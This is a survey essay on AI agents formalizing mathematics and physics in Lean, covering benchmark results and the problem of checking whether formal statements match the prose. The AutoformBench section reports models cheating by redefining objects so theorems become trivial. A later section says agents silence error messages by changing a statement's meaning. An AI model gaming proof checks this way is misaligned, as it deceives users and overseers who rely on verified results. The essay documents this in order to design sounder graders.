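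None of this weakens the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out that proving one statement that someone has already translated correctly is much easier than translating every definition and argument in a text.

### Finite simple groups in 24 days

A group is a collection of transformations in which combining any two gives another and each can be undone. The 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same are an example. Finite groups break down into simple groups, somewhat as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of these building blocks. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

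Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a complete Lean version that took 24 days and has 43.1 million lines. The company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents that worked on it. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors, so this project probably involved much more human work than the Fermat one.

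Most of the errors found during the formalization were minor: misprints, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses. But the team also had to resolve 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cureton and colleagues found a problem in a published argument for it and used a different one. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, describes the outcome as a wrong proof of a true theorem.

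This is the best evidence so far that automatic formalization can improve a literature as well as copy it. The proof is so long that few people could check all of it, but an agent formalizing it in Lean can't skip any steps, because Lean checks each one.

### Armstrong's papers, and how to read the cases

Armstrong, a mathematician at the Sorbonne who works on partial differential equations, formalized several major results with collaborators in two or three weeks. One was the Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem, which limits where solutions to the equations of fluid flow could break down. Its formalization took 414,000 lines and roughly 48 hours. They also formalized some of Armstrong's own papers, which is about the best situation for faithfulness, since the writer knows what they meant. Anyone with a $200 subscription to Claude or ChatGPT can try the method, though Armstrong has several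 subscriptions and a server with many processors.

| Source | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | 13 million |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 24 days | 43.1 million |
| Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem | about 48 hours | 414,000 |
| Two regularity theorems for fluid flow | about 48 hours | 208,000 |
| Armstrong and Vicol's 145-page paper | about 36 hours | 270,000 |
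| A paper by Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol | 1–2 days | 87,000 |

Large formalizations used to take years. Lee (2026) recalls in *(auto)formalization, but why* that formalizing the proof of Kepler's conjecture about stacking spheres took a large team ten years. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, which checked a theorem whose author wanted it verified, ran from December 2020 to July 2022.

The line counts are a poor measure of achievement. About 2.5 million of the 13 million lines in the Fermat formalization are generated boilerplate, and Asher reports that Anthropic says the code is much longer than it needs to be. Still, the formalizations have about 2,900 lines per printed page for the classification and about 1,900 for Armstrong and Vicol's paper, which gives some idea of how much a mathematician normally leaves to the reader or to earlier work.

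These cases are also selected for success, because a company that spends a month failing to formalize a theorem has little reason to announce it. They show that such projects are possible, but they cannot be used to estimate a success rate.

### Formal Papers

Google DeepMind's Formal Papers, a less selective collection, appeared in December 2026. Earlier that year, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) had built a system, described in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, that directs thousands of agents to formalize textbooks. Formal Papers applies the idea to research papers. Noles, in *DeepMind turned 28,000 papers into code*, counts 27,939 papers in mathematics and computer science, nearly all formalized by the company's Gemini 4. About 94% date from 2020 or later.

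The entries for 1,109 papers, or 4%, list key results as refuted, and this figure got the most attention. The rate is 2.1% in mathematics and 5.9% in computer science. These papers do not necessarily contain false theorems, because a bad translation can turn a true theorem into a false one.

Suppose a paper states at the start that all its graphs are connected, and later proves that a graph with n points and n − 1 lines contains no loop. If the translator leaves out this assumption, Lean will accept a disproof of the translated theorem, since a triangle plus a separate fourth point has four points, three lines and a loop. To discover that the error is in the translation, someone has to compare it with the paper, which takes much longer than running Lean.

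Google DeepMind describes its *Formal Papers* collection as experimental and warns that people still need to verify whether the Lean statements match the papers. The warning also covers the wording of "megatheorems", major results that the papers cite. If a formalization assumes a slightly too strong version of such a theorem, Lean will accept conclusions that don't follow from the real one.

Zeilberger (2026) reports that Formal Papers found a faulty step in the proof of a lemma in one of Zeilberger's papers, along with an easy fix. The lemma itself was correct, which is probably why the referees missed the mistake. Zeilberger needed to reread only one passage to confirm the finding, and calls this kind of project "undeniably useful", though parts of the Lean code are sloppy in Zeilberger's view. This is an example of a good outcome, but a single report can't show how often Formal Papers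 is right.

### AutoformBench: the missing denominator

Arnal and colleagues, mostly at Meta, tested nine models on the same 341 tasks, so their results include the failures. They took theorems from 24 advanced textbooks, sets of lecture notes and other sources. Experts with at least a PhD wrote each statement and the definitions it needed in Lean, and other experts reviewed their work. The models then had to supply the proofs. They could read the source's informal proof, search Mathlib and run Lean, but had no internet access and could spend at most $200 on each task.

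Arnal and colleagues observe that many leading models tend to cheat, for instance by redefining an object so that the theorem becomes trivial. The grader therefore puts the model's proof into a fresh copy of the task, confirms that the statement hasn't changed, and runs a second, independent proof checker.

| Model | Tasks solved, out of 341 | Share | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 82% | 2.7 |
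| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 62% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 | 59% | 5.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 53% | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 | 53% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 52% | 2.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 48% | 11.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 | 45% | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 44% | 9.7 |

The last column compares each model's cost with the cheapest model's cost on the same task, and gives the median over the 129 tasks that all nine models solved. All nine failed on the same 59 tasks. GPT-6 Astra was the only model to solve another 66, and the other models together solved only one task that it missed.

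These scores fit the case reports reasonably well. The best model proves most theorems at this level but fails on about one in six, and weaker models fail on about half. A model that fails to prove a theorem with $200 might succeed with a larger budget, given how much more Anthropic spent on Fermat. But Arnal and colleagues chose material with enough of its foundations already in Mathlib for a model to make progress, so a random theorem from the research literature could be harder.

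They conclude that success depends mainly on building what Mathlib lacks and less on the branch of mathematics. In GPT-6 Astra's accepted solutions, supporting definitions and lemmas make up 94% of the proof code that the result relies on. Nearly three-quarters of the solutions introduce new definitions. The longer GPT-6 Astra's solution to a task, the fewer models tended to solve it (a correlation of −0.84).

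The correlation alone doesn't prove the point, because a hard theorem might need a long proof even with a perfect library. Results also varied by branch of mathematics. Every model solved at least 21 of the 25 tasks in high-dimensional statistics, while even GPT-6 Astra solved only 11 of the 27 on elliptic curves. Arnal and colleagues didn't find much specialisation, since tasks that were hard for one model were mostly hard for the others.

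The result most relevant to translation comes from a side experiment in which Arnal and colleagues removed the textbook and left only the Lean statement and its definitions. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the textbook and 200 without it, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 136 and 133. Both models had consulted the textbook in over 93% of the runs where they had it, and in a few cases it clearly supplied the idea they needed. But once the statement was in Lean, the textbook usually added little to the mathematics the models had already learned. AutoformBench therefore tests proving. Experts had already done the translation into Lean, which is the step people most need to check in this kind of work.

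### Should everything be formalized now?

Asher argues that it should, in a single coordinated project. Every group that formalizes a new result now has to formalize much of the background knowledge itself, and Asher wants mathematicians to do that work once, for everyone. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI's AI disproved a famous conjecture about distances between points in the plane. The disproof is short but relies on number theory that Mathlib didn't contain. A Lean version that assumed two results from that theory took about 33,000 lines, and one that assumed nothing took 1.2 million. By that measure, 97% of the work was background.

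Asher quotes an estimate that formalizing all known mathematics would take 10 billion lines. At the pace of the Fermat run, one team of agents would need about 23 years to write them, so a hundred teams could do it in three months. Long build times would make the result hard to maintain. The Fermat code takes about five and a half hours to build on a machine with 96 processor cores. If build time grew in proportion to length, 10 billion lines would take almost six months to build on that machine.

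The most serious objection comes from Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who have spent years formalizing mathematics and support using AI for it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, they argue that when nobody doubts a theorem, a formal proof is valuable only if people can use it to do more mathematics. For example, in February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to finish a project on packing spheres in higher dimensions before the human team could. The team tried to clean up the AI's code, found this more trouble than it was worth, and threw it away. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues expect the Fermat code to have little lasting value as well, and Buzzard is continuing with a more modern proof.

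Poor definitions would be especially harmful because everything built later depends on them. One project might define a graph as a set of lines and another as a rule for which points are neighbours. Both are correct, but a theorem about one doesn't apply to the other until somebody formally connects the two definitions, and a big library has thousands of definitions. Asher acknowledges that the projects on Fermat, sphere packing and distances in the plane each rebuilt background mathematics in incompatible forms.

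Both sides want one library with good definitions and expect AI to write most of it, so they agree on more than their titles suggest. They disagree about whether speed puts such a library at risk. Asher thinks delay means spending resources on the same foundations again and again. Avigad and colleagues fear that a rushed library would discourage anyone from building a better one, and write that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all".

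That last claim seems too strong for cases like the classification of finite simple groups, where the errors were worth finding even if nobody reuses the code. But the sphere-packing episode supports it as a warning about libraries. The best test so far of whether agents can write reusable code is Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, released in November 2026. It covers a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry in 16 million lines and links every Lean declaration to the passage it came from. Axiom calls it the largest reusable library of formal mathematics. Its reusability will depend on how many other people build on it, and they have had only a month to do so.

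### What carries over to science

Lean can check a proof without observing the world, so an agent can retry as often as its budget allows. In another experiment, Arnal and colleagues removed both tools for running Lean but still let the models read, search and edit files. On a set of 72 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from about 43 to 4. An agent that translates a biology paper is always in a similar position, because its solver will accept nearly any equations and it takes an experiment to find out whether they describe the cell.

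Mathematical texts also aim to state every assumption. The Stacks Project makes this an explicit editorial rule and records the earlier results that each step relies on. Few scientific papers are nearly as explicit, and background reading cannot recover a choice that the author never made.

Mathematicians make mistakes and omit hypotheses, as Axiom found, but the mistakes tend to be found because a false statement has no proof. One of AutoformBench's sources, a text on optimisation, omits two factors of one half from a formula for a minimum. In one of the simplest cases, the printed formula gives −6 instead of −3. The experts corrected it before the test. If they had translated it as printed, Lean would not have accepted any legitimate proof of it. In contrast, if an epidemic paper printed β as 0.03 instead of 0.3, a solver would run the model without detecting the error.

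Finally, any accepted proof of a theorem will do. When GPT-5.6 Sol proved the same theorem three times, it usually took the same route, but a different route would have established the theorem with equal certainty. The three versions of planned behaviour, however, gave different predictions, so they were not interchangeable.

The methods of organisation should transfer well. A team assembling a model of a cell from a thousand papers could use a dependency graph, frozen statements and separate agents that audit each claim before anyone builds on it. The team could also formalize the mathematics in a scientific paper directly in Lean. For the epidemic example, an agent could prove that cases double about every 2.5 days if R0 is 3 and everybody recovers after exactly ten days. Checking the assumption about recovery would still require examining patients.

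## Physics and chemistry written in proof assistants

Some physicists and chemists now write their own theories in Lean. A mathematician can assume whatever is interesting, but a physicist who assumes that friction is negligible wants this to be true of an actual machine, and no proof can show that it is. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) notes that a proof also cannot show that the formal statement expresses the intended physics.

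Physlib, formerly HepLean and PhysLean, is the largest physics library in Lean and was started by Tooby-Smith. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) counts 207,000 lines and 13,915 definitions, theorems and similar items in it, about an eighteenth as many items as in Mathlib. The count excludes PhyslibAlpha, a separate area where contributions, including AI-generated ones, get a lighter review. Physlib covers basic electromagnetism and parts of quantum information, quantum field theory and string theory. *Physics as Code* (2026) describes its reusable toolkit for SU(5) models, which would unify three of the four fundamental forces.

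Contributors to Physlib start with a model or an equation, as a physics paper would, and prove its consequences. The library has no single list of laws from which everything else follows, but someone may later derive a given starting point from something more fundamental.

### Langmuir's equation as a theorem

When a gas touches a solid, some of its molecules stick to the surface, a process called adsorption. In 1918 Irving Langmuir published an equation for the fraction of the surface they cover at a given pressure. Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues wrote the equation's short derivation in Lean in *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover* (2022).

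Let P be the pressure, S the concentration of empty surface sites, and A the concentration of occupied ones. The constants k_ad and k_d set how fast molecules stick to the surface and leave it.

| Assumption | As a hypothesis | What it requires of a real surface |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules stick in proportion to the pressure and the empty sites | r_ad = k_ad·P·S | Every site is equally sticky, however full the surface is |
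| Molecules leave in proportion to the occupied sites | r_d = k_d·A | Neighbouring molecules don't hold one another in place |
| The two rates balance | r_ad = r_d | The gas has had time to settle |
| A site is either empty or holds one molecule | total sites = S + A | No second layer forms |
| Two quantities aren't zero | k_d ≠ 0, S ≠ 0 | Molecules can leave, and some sites are empty |

In a compact version, adapted here to current Lean, the statement is

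```
theorem langmuir (P K k_ad k_d S A : ℝ)
    (balance : k_ad * P * S = k_d * A)
    (some_empty : S ≠ 0) (can_leave : k_d ≠ 0)
    (ratio : K = k_ad / k_d) :
    A / (S + A) = K * P / (1 + K * P)
```

and Lean checks algebra that amounts to this, with θ for the fraction covered:

```
A = K·P·S                             divide the balance by k_d
θ = A/(S + A) = K·P·S/(S + K·P·S)     substitute for A
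θ = K·P/(1 + K·P)                     cancel S
```

The conditions about zero came up only during formalization, but they have a physical meaning. If k_d were zero, no molecule would ever leave, and the pressure wouldn't determine the coverage.

The theorem doesn't require the quantities to be positive, though. With K = 1, P = −0.5 and S = 2, it gives A = −1 and a coverage of −100%. Lean accepts this because the theorem is about real numbers, which only the reader interprets as pressures and molecules.

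The physical assumptions matter much more. Suppose half of a surface's sites bind the gas strongly, with K = 20 per bar, and the other half weakly, with K = 0.2 per bar. At 1 bar the coverage is 56%. A chemist who fits Langmuir's equation to that one measurement gets K ≈ 1.27 per bar. The equation then predicts a coverage of 11% at 0.1 bar, but the true coverage is 34%. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply to this surface because no single K describes it, which only measurements at several pressures would reveal.

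Formal code doesn't prevent errors in the text printed beside it either. In the manuscript that Bobbin and colleagues submitted, one equation used the symbol for empty sites instead of the symbol for total sites. Neither they nor the peer reviewers noticed the error, but someone who read the paper online did.

### Units, limits and approximations

Because every quantity in the Langmuir proof is a plain real number, Lean would let someone add a pressure to a concentration. The method in *Automated Reasoning for Physical Quantities, Units, and Measurements in Isabelle/HOL* (2023) prevents this by giving each quantity a list of exponents for dimensions such as length, mass and time. In that order, a speed has (1, 0, −1) and a force has (1, 1, −2). Multiplying two quantities adds their lists, and only quantities with the same list can be added.

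A unit-checking system like this could catch someone putting β = 0.3 into the epidemic equation that doesn't divide by N, but only if its designer had made "person" a unit, which it isn't in the SI. It can't catch a wrong numerical factor, since mv² and ½mv² are both energies. Krippendorf and colleagues give a sample proof that a particle's kinetic energy is never negative, and the same proof would work without the ½. Many physics projects therefore accept a definition only once its author has proved characteristic facts about it, such as known special cases and limits. For kinetic energy, proving that its derivative with respect to velocity is the momentum, mv, would establish the ½.

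By convention, Lean gives every function a derivative everywhere, setting it to zero where no true derivative exists. Bobbin and colleagues first tried to define a constant function as one whose derivative is zero, but a function that jumps can also meet that definition. For example, a ball that went instantly from rest to 10 metres per second would have zero acceleration at every moment. They had to add the hypothesis that the motion is differentiable.

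While working on limits, Bobbin and colleagues found an unstated condition in a classic 1938 paper by Brunauer, Emmett and Teller. The paper extended Langmuir's theory to gases that adsorb in many layers, and the result is now called BET theory. In its formula, the volume of adsorbed gas becomes infinite at a certain pressure. Brunauer, Emmett and Teller took this to be the saturation pressure, where the gas condenses, because the volume becomes infinite there too. Their argument works only if one of the theory's constants, C, is at least 1. Otherwise the formula becomes infinite at two pressures, and with C = 0.5 the second is twice the first. Bobbin and colleagues took the match with the saturation pressure as a hypothesis instead of proving it, though the gap looks easy to close, since a rising pressure reaches the lower point first.

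Approximations need the most care. Textbooks derive the period of a pendulum, 2π√(L/g), by replacing sin θ with θ "for small angles". A careless translator could write this as the hypothesis that sin θ = θ for every θ. Since sin π = 0, this hypothesis implies π = 0, and Lean can prove anything from a contradiction. The resulting theorem would be well-formed but wouldn't describe any pendulum.

A careful translator can either assume the simplified equation of motion and prove the period exactly for an ideal pendulum that obeys it, or keep the true equation and prove a bound on the error. For a pendulum that swings 10° to each side, the true period is about 0.19% longer than the simplified equation gives, so a clock designed with that equation would lose nearly three minutes a day. Krippendorf and colleagues write that physicists don't habitually record such bounds and the range where they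 hold, and that formalization would require them to. The claim about formalization seems too strong, because the first option is also valid Lean and takes much less work.

They also advise against adding physical assumptions to Lean as axioms, because an axiom that contradicts the rest of mathematics would undermine every result that depends on it. If the same assumption were a hypothesis of one theorem, it would make only that theorem useless.

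### A false theorem about the Higgs field

A formal language also forces writers to fix the order of "there is" and "for every", which English often blurs. Boyle's law states that, for a fixed amount of gas at constant temperature, there is a number k such that pressure times volume equals k in every state. Bobbin and colleagues note that the order matters. With the order reversed, the statement becomes "in every state there is a number k that equals pressure times volume", which is true of any gas because k can be different each time.

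An error that amounts to the same swap invalidated a theorem in a widely cited physics paper. The two-Higgs-doublet model, a popular extension of the Standard Model of particle physics, has a formula, V, for the potential energy of two Higgs fields. V must have a lower bound, or the fields could release energy without end. In 2006, *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model*, by Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues, gave a condition for such a bound. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, meant to add the condition to Physlib as a routine exercise and found that it doesn't guarantee a lower bound.

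For this purpose, a combination of the fields has a size K₀, which is never negative, and a direction k, made of three numbers (k₁, k₂, k₃) whose squares add up to at most 1. The energy is

```
V = K₀·J₂(k) + K₀²·J₄(k)
```

where J₂ and J₄ depend only on the direction. The condition was that in every direction J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ isn't negative. This does give V a floor in each direction, but stability requires a single floor for all of them. Tooby-Smith's counterexample is a potential with

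```
J₂ = k₂        J₄ = (1 − k₁)²
```

It meets the condition because J₄ is zero only when k₁ = 1, and then k₂ must also be zero. In the directions k = (cos t, −sin t, 0) for small t, the lowest energy is about −1/t², which is −100 at t = 0.1 and −10,000 at t = 0.01. The energy has a lower bound in every direction but no lower bound overall.

The error probably has little practical effect, because it affects only potentials on the border between stable and unstable, and many physicists use just the J₄ part when they test for stability. Tooby-Smith believes this is the first non-trivial error in a physics paper found through formalization, and worries that there are many more, because this was one of the first papers anyone tried to formalize. One paper can't establish how common such errors are, but this error is better evidence than one in a suspect paper would be, since Tooby-Smith chose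 the paper for being easy to formalize and likely to be correct. People wrote and checked the Lean code without extensive use of AI.

### Language models as translators of physics

*FormalScience* (Meadows, Zhang and Freitas, 2026) gives the most informative results on automatic translation. Language models translated the statements of 200 university-level problems, mostly in quantum mechanics and electromagnetism, into Lean. Two other language models, GPT-4.1 mini and a small Qwen model, judged whether each translation kept the problem's logical content.

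| Translator | Accepted by Lean | Content kept (GPT-4.1 mini) | Content kept (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, one attempt | 14.5% | 76.5% | 28% |
| GPT-5.1, with Lean's error messages | 17% | 82% | 35% |
| Kimina, a small specialised model, one attempt | 51.5% | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B as an agent | 31% | 72.5% | – |
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, guided by a physicist | 100% | 72% | – |

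Among the single attempts, Kimina's output was the most likely to compile but among the least likely to express the intended meaning. Both judges rank GPT-5.1 first for content, but their percentages for it differ so much that neither deserves much weight. Newer models would surely produce more statements that compile in Lean.

The last row is the dataset itself, which one physicist built with the two models in a month for about $50. Every entry compiles, so Meadows and colleagues could examine what Lean had verified in each. In over three-quarters of the quantum mechanics entries, the translation had replaced a physical object with a simpler one. One problem concerned a quantum state, which is a vector, but the Lean version used a single complex number and verified only that a number times its conjugate is its squared magnitude. Another problem required integrating along a path through space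 to find an electrical energy, but Lean verified only that x − 0 = x.

Krippendorf and colleagues describe a similar failure in libraries, where a theorem is named after a physical law but its proof only unfolds a definition that already contains the law.

Some changes were improvements. In about a quarter of the entries, the Lean version stated a premise that the physicist's version had left out, such as that a denominator isn't zero. Only 2% of entries had this change and no other. Meadows and colleagues attribute much of the drift to Mathlib's lack of ready-made notation for vector calculus or quantum states. If they are right, a good physics library should reduce it.

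The pipeline in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) uses such a library and a review step aimed at these failures. It first splits an olympiad physics problem into physical laws, given values, earlier results and the claim to prove. A reviewer then rejects any Lean statement that omits a law, is trivially true or assumes the answer, and the pipeline freezes the statements that pass.

Another way to test a translation is to solve the translated problem and compare the answer with the textbook's. *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to 20 problems about moving objects, using a logic for motion that can change abruptly. With the best of five attempts counted, OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 14, GPT-4.1 on nine and GPT-4o on four. o3's translations of the other six problems were too complicated for the checking software, so some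 of them may be correct.

In one worked example, a point covers half a distance at velocity v₀, then spends half of its remaining time at v₁ and half at v₂. The problem asks for the average velocity. One formal version let every stage last zero seconds, which made any answer correct, but an automatic check caught the error. The repaired version still disagreed with the textbook, whose answer depends on unstated assumptions, including that v₁ + v₂ is positive. If v₁ = 5 and v₂ = −5, the point returns to the halfway mark and never arrives, yet the textbook's formula gives an average velocity of zero.

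Other benchmarks supply the formal statement and test only the proof. For *Lean4Physics*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) had experts write 200 statements from textbooks and competitions, and allowed each model 16 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro proved 39.5% of them with the researchers' own library of units and physical laws, and 7.5% without it. (They call the library PhysLib, but it isn't Tooby-Smith's.) Even with the library, Gemini proved none of the 34 hardest. These scores are more than a year old, and models have since become far better at proofs in Lean. Newer benchmarks are more ambitious, such as *AxQM* (2026), which draws on the exercises of a whole textbook on quantum computing.

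### A formal library as the base of a world model

Krippendorf and colleagues suggest that formal libraries could complement neural networks that learn to predict the world from data. An AI system could use the library to reason about physics with every assumption stated explicitly. A library could also support conclusions that no simulator can reach. A proof can cover every model in a class, whereas simulating a million candidate models of dark matter doesn't show what the next one will do.

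One objection is that most useful science consists of approximate, local models that nobody can derive from fundamental law. When one of Bobbin's co-authors described their BET proof to a chemist who does adsorption experiments, the chemist replied, "but BET isn't accurate." Chemists still use BET theory to estimate the surface area of porous materials. *LeanBET* (2026) presents a program that calculates this estimate, with proofs about its main steps. The program matches an established one to machine precision on 18 of 19 sets of measurements. That is good evidence that the calculation is right, but both programs use BET theory and so share its errors.

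A model can be formalized without being derived from fundamental law. Langmuir's equation was written in Lean without any quantum mechanics, and Physlib allows any model as a starting point. But the lack of a derivation affects how much the proof is worth. The mathematics of the two-Higgs-doublet model was hard enough that a mistake survived for 20 years. For Langmuir's equation, Lean checked three lines of algebra that nobody doubted, while the threefold error on the surface with two kinds of site came entirely from a hypothesis. Krippendorf and colleagues partly agree: they expect theoretical physics with long or disputed derivations to benefit first, and they warn that in a field like history a formal proof could give "a false certificate of value".

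A proved error bound could make an idealization a sound abstraction. The pendulum has such a bound because physicists can solve the full equation and compare. A catalyst or an epidemic has no full equation, so any bound has to come from measurement. To be useful in a world model, a library entry for Langmuir's equation would need to record which gases and surfaces people have tested the equation on, at what pressures, and how far off it was. Lean could store that record, but it couldn't check whether the measurements were right.

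## Audits and theory of faithfulness: does the formal text say what the prose said?

Lean certifies that a conclusion follows from formal assumptions, but it can't check whether the formal statement matches what the writer meant. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn mathematicians that they still have to read the formal statement to check that it is the one they intended.

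Take the claim "Vaccinating 70% of the town prevents an epidemic." A translator might write this, with v for the vaccinated share of the town:

```
theorem plan_works (R0 v : ℝ) (share : v ≤ 1) (plan : v = 70) :
    R0 * (1 - v) < 1 := by
  linarith
```

The conclusion is a fair translation, because an epidemic can't grow if each case infects fewer than one unvaccinated person on average. The mistake is in the hypothesis "plan", which gives 70% as 70 instead of 0.7. No number is both at most 1 and equal to 70, so the hypotheses contradict each other and any conclusion follows from them. Lean accepts the theorem even for R0 = 6, when vaccinating 70% of the town isn't enough. With 0.7 in place of 70, the proof would fail, because the claim is false whenever R0 is above about 3.3.

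An unsuitable definition can cause the same trouble:

```
noncomputable def R0 (β γ : ℝ) : ℝ := β / γ

theorem no_epidemic (β : ℝ) : R0 β 0 ≤ 1 := by
  simp [R0]
```

In words, a disease from which nobody ever recovers can't cause an epidemic. This is backwards, since people who stay infectious for longer infect more people. The proof works because Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero.

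Automatic translators make this kind of mistake on real textbooks. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), an agent translated the statement that a nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the formal conditions without containing the identity, so the Lean statement is false. One of the two language models that judged the translation and one of the three human reviewers gave it 10 out of 10.

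### Definitions from Wikipedia and research papers

People usually notice that a theorem is false when they can't prove it. Definitions have no proofs, so a wrong one can go unnoticed for much longer. Zhang, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *Autoformalization in the Wild*, tested language models on translating real machine learning definitions from Wikipedia and conference papers into Isabelle.

GPT-4o, the best of the three models overall, produced code that Isabelle accepted for 25% of a standard set of competition problems, but for only 11% of the 46 Wikipedia definitions and 13% of the 30 from papers. Many of the failures were superficial. When Zhang, Valentino and Freitas replaced only the list of imported libraries, the Wikipedia figure rose to 35%. Giving GPT-4o the relevant library definitions in its instructions lowered that figure to 20%.

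GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models write far more code that compiles. The study also measured only whether the code was well-formed. One of its examples shows why this isn't enough. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that item i beats item j as

```
p_i / (p_i + p_j)
```

where both scores are positive. Isabelle rejected GPT-4o's version because it imported a library without real numbers. With the right library Isabelle would accept it, although the code never requires the scores to be positive. Scores of 2 and −1 would then give a "probability" of 2.

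### Five ways to check meaning

| Method | How it works | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | Software turns the formal text into prose, and somebody compares this with the original | A second mistake that hides the first |
| Equivalence proof | A prover derives each of two formal versions from the other | A mistake that both versions share |
| Language-model judge | A model compares the prose with the formal text and gives a grade | Mistakes that the judge would make too |
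| Known examples | Somebody tries the formal version on cases with known answers | Anything the examples don't touch |
| Expert review | People who know the subject read the formal text | Oddities of the formal language, such as division by zero |

Back-translation is appealing because the reader doesn't need to know Lean. An exact back-translation of the vaccination theorem would begin "if v is at most 1 and v equals 70", which most readers would question. But a language model could easily write "if 70% of the town is vaccinated", because such sentences are usually worded that way, hiding the contradiction. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *KELPS*, found that back-translation lost meaning and added errors, so they used a language-model judge instead. Bastounis and colleagues object that somebody also has to check the back-translation against the formal text, which is the original problem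 in reverse.

An equivalence proof gives much firmer evidence when one of the two versions is already known to be good. *Beyond Compilation* took 40 expert-approved translations and tried to prove 183 other versions equivalent to them. It succeeded for 113 (62%). The other 70 may differ in meaning, or the prover may have been too weak to prove them equivalent.

A stronger prover can also make an equivalence test accept a wrong translation. In an example from Bastounis and colleagues, a translator writes "there are infinitely many prime numbers" instead of "there are infinitely many odd numbers". Both statements are true, so a strong prover can derive each from the other by ignoring the premise and proving the conclusion directly. The test would then treat all true theorems as equivalent. The version in *Beyond Compilation* requires each proof to use its premise, which helps, though a strong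 prover might still use a premise it doesn't need.

Testing a formal statement on known examples takes little effort and catches many errors. For instance, trying the set that contains only the zero matrix immediately exposes the faulty statement about matrices. An agent can also try to derive a contradiction from a theorem's hypotheses alone. This would expose the vaccination theorem but not the recovery theorem, whose fault is in a definition. Xena recommends running tests before treating AI-written Lean code as evidence that a theorem is correct, and noted in November 2026 that nobody had done this systematically for OpenAI's 722 papers.

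Experts are the usual standard for judging the other methods, but they disagree too. In *Beyond Compilation*, three reviewers independently graded translations of 59 university-level statements, and pairs of reviewers agreed 76% to 91% of the time. On a harder set, containing only translations that a language model had rejected, pairs agreed 70% to 75% of the time. A majority of the reviewers also passed two translations with errors that Lean later confirmed. One of these translations had dropped the condition a ≤ b, without which the statement is false.

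Practice should help people check formal statements. Liehr and colleagues trained their research group with a game in which a language model writes two Lean versions of a theorem, one with a subtle mistake, and the players have to find it. They report that learning to read Lean takes much less time than learning to write proofs in it.

### How good are language-model judges?

Of these methods, only judges can easily cover thousands of statements without a reference translation. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) gives its judge a checklist that covers swapped arguments, reversed implications, the scope of "not" and "every", and claims that something *may* happen translated as claims that it does. The judge must also quote the relevant words of the source before giving a verdict.

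*Beyond Compilation* has the most detailed measurements. It tested systems on translating 227 statements, without their proofs, from four university textbooks. A translation passed if it compiled and two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both gave it at least 9 out of 10. On the 59 translations described above, this rule agreed with the majority of the human reviewers 54 times (92%). The reviewers agreed with 44 of its 46 acceptances and 10 of its 13 rejections, so three of its five errors were rejections of good translations.

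| Translator | Compiles | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 24% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 with Lean's error messages | 89% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 with error messages, search and a drafting model | 87% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96% | 83% |

(GPT-5.2 was the only judge for the last two rows.)

Lean's error messages helped GPT-5.2 a great deal, but they also raised the number of translations that compiled but failed the judges from 9 to 76. An agent can often get rid of an error message by changing what the statement means. The agent with every tool produced 67 translations that compiled but failed the judges. Humans reviewed all of them and confirmed 54 as failures, so at least 24% of the statements had a translation that Lean accepted but that meant something else.

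The newest models do much better than the last column suggests. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 that compiled but were rejected by GPT-5.2, and classified only four as real errors. They attributed most of the rest to grading mistakes by GPT-5.2, which had given almost identical translations a 10 and a 2. Some of the evidence for this doesn't depend on the reviewers' judgment, because in nine cases where GPT-5.2 had graded two translations differently, Lean proofs showed that they were equivalent.

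When bad translations are rare, most of a judge's rejections can be wrong, just as most positive results can be false when screening for a rare disease. Suppose a judge misjudges 10% of good translations and 10% of bad ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are bad, it rejects 270 bad ones and 70 good ones, so 79% of its rejections are correct. If only ten are bad, it rejects nine bad ones and 99 good ones, so 8% of its rejections are correct. As translators improve, experts who check the rejected translations will spend most of their time on false alarms.

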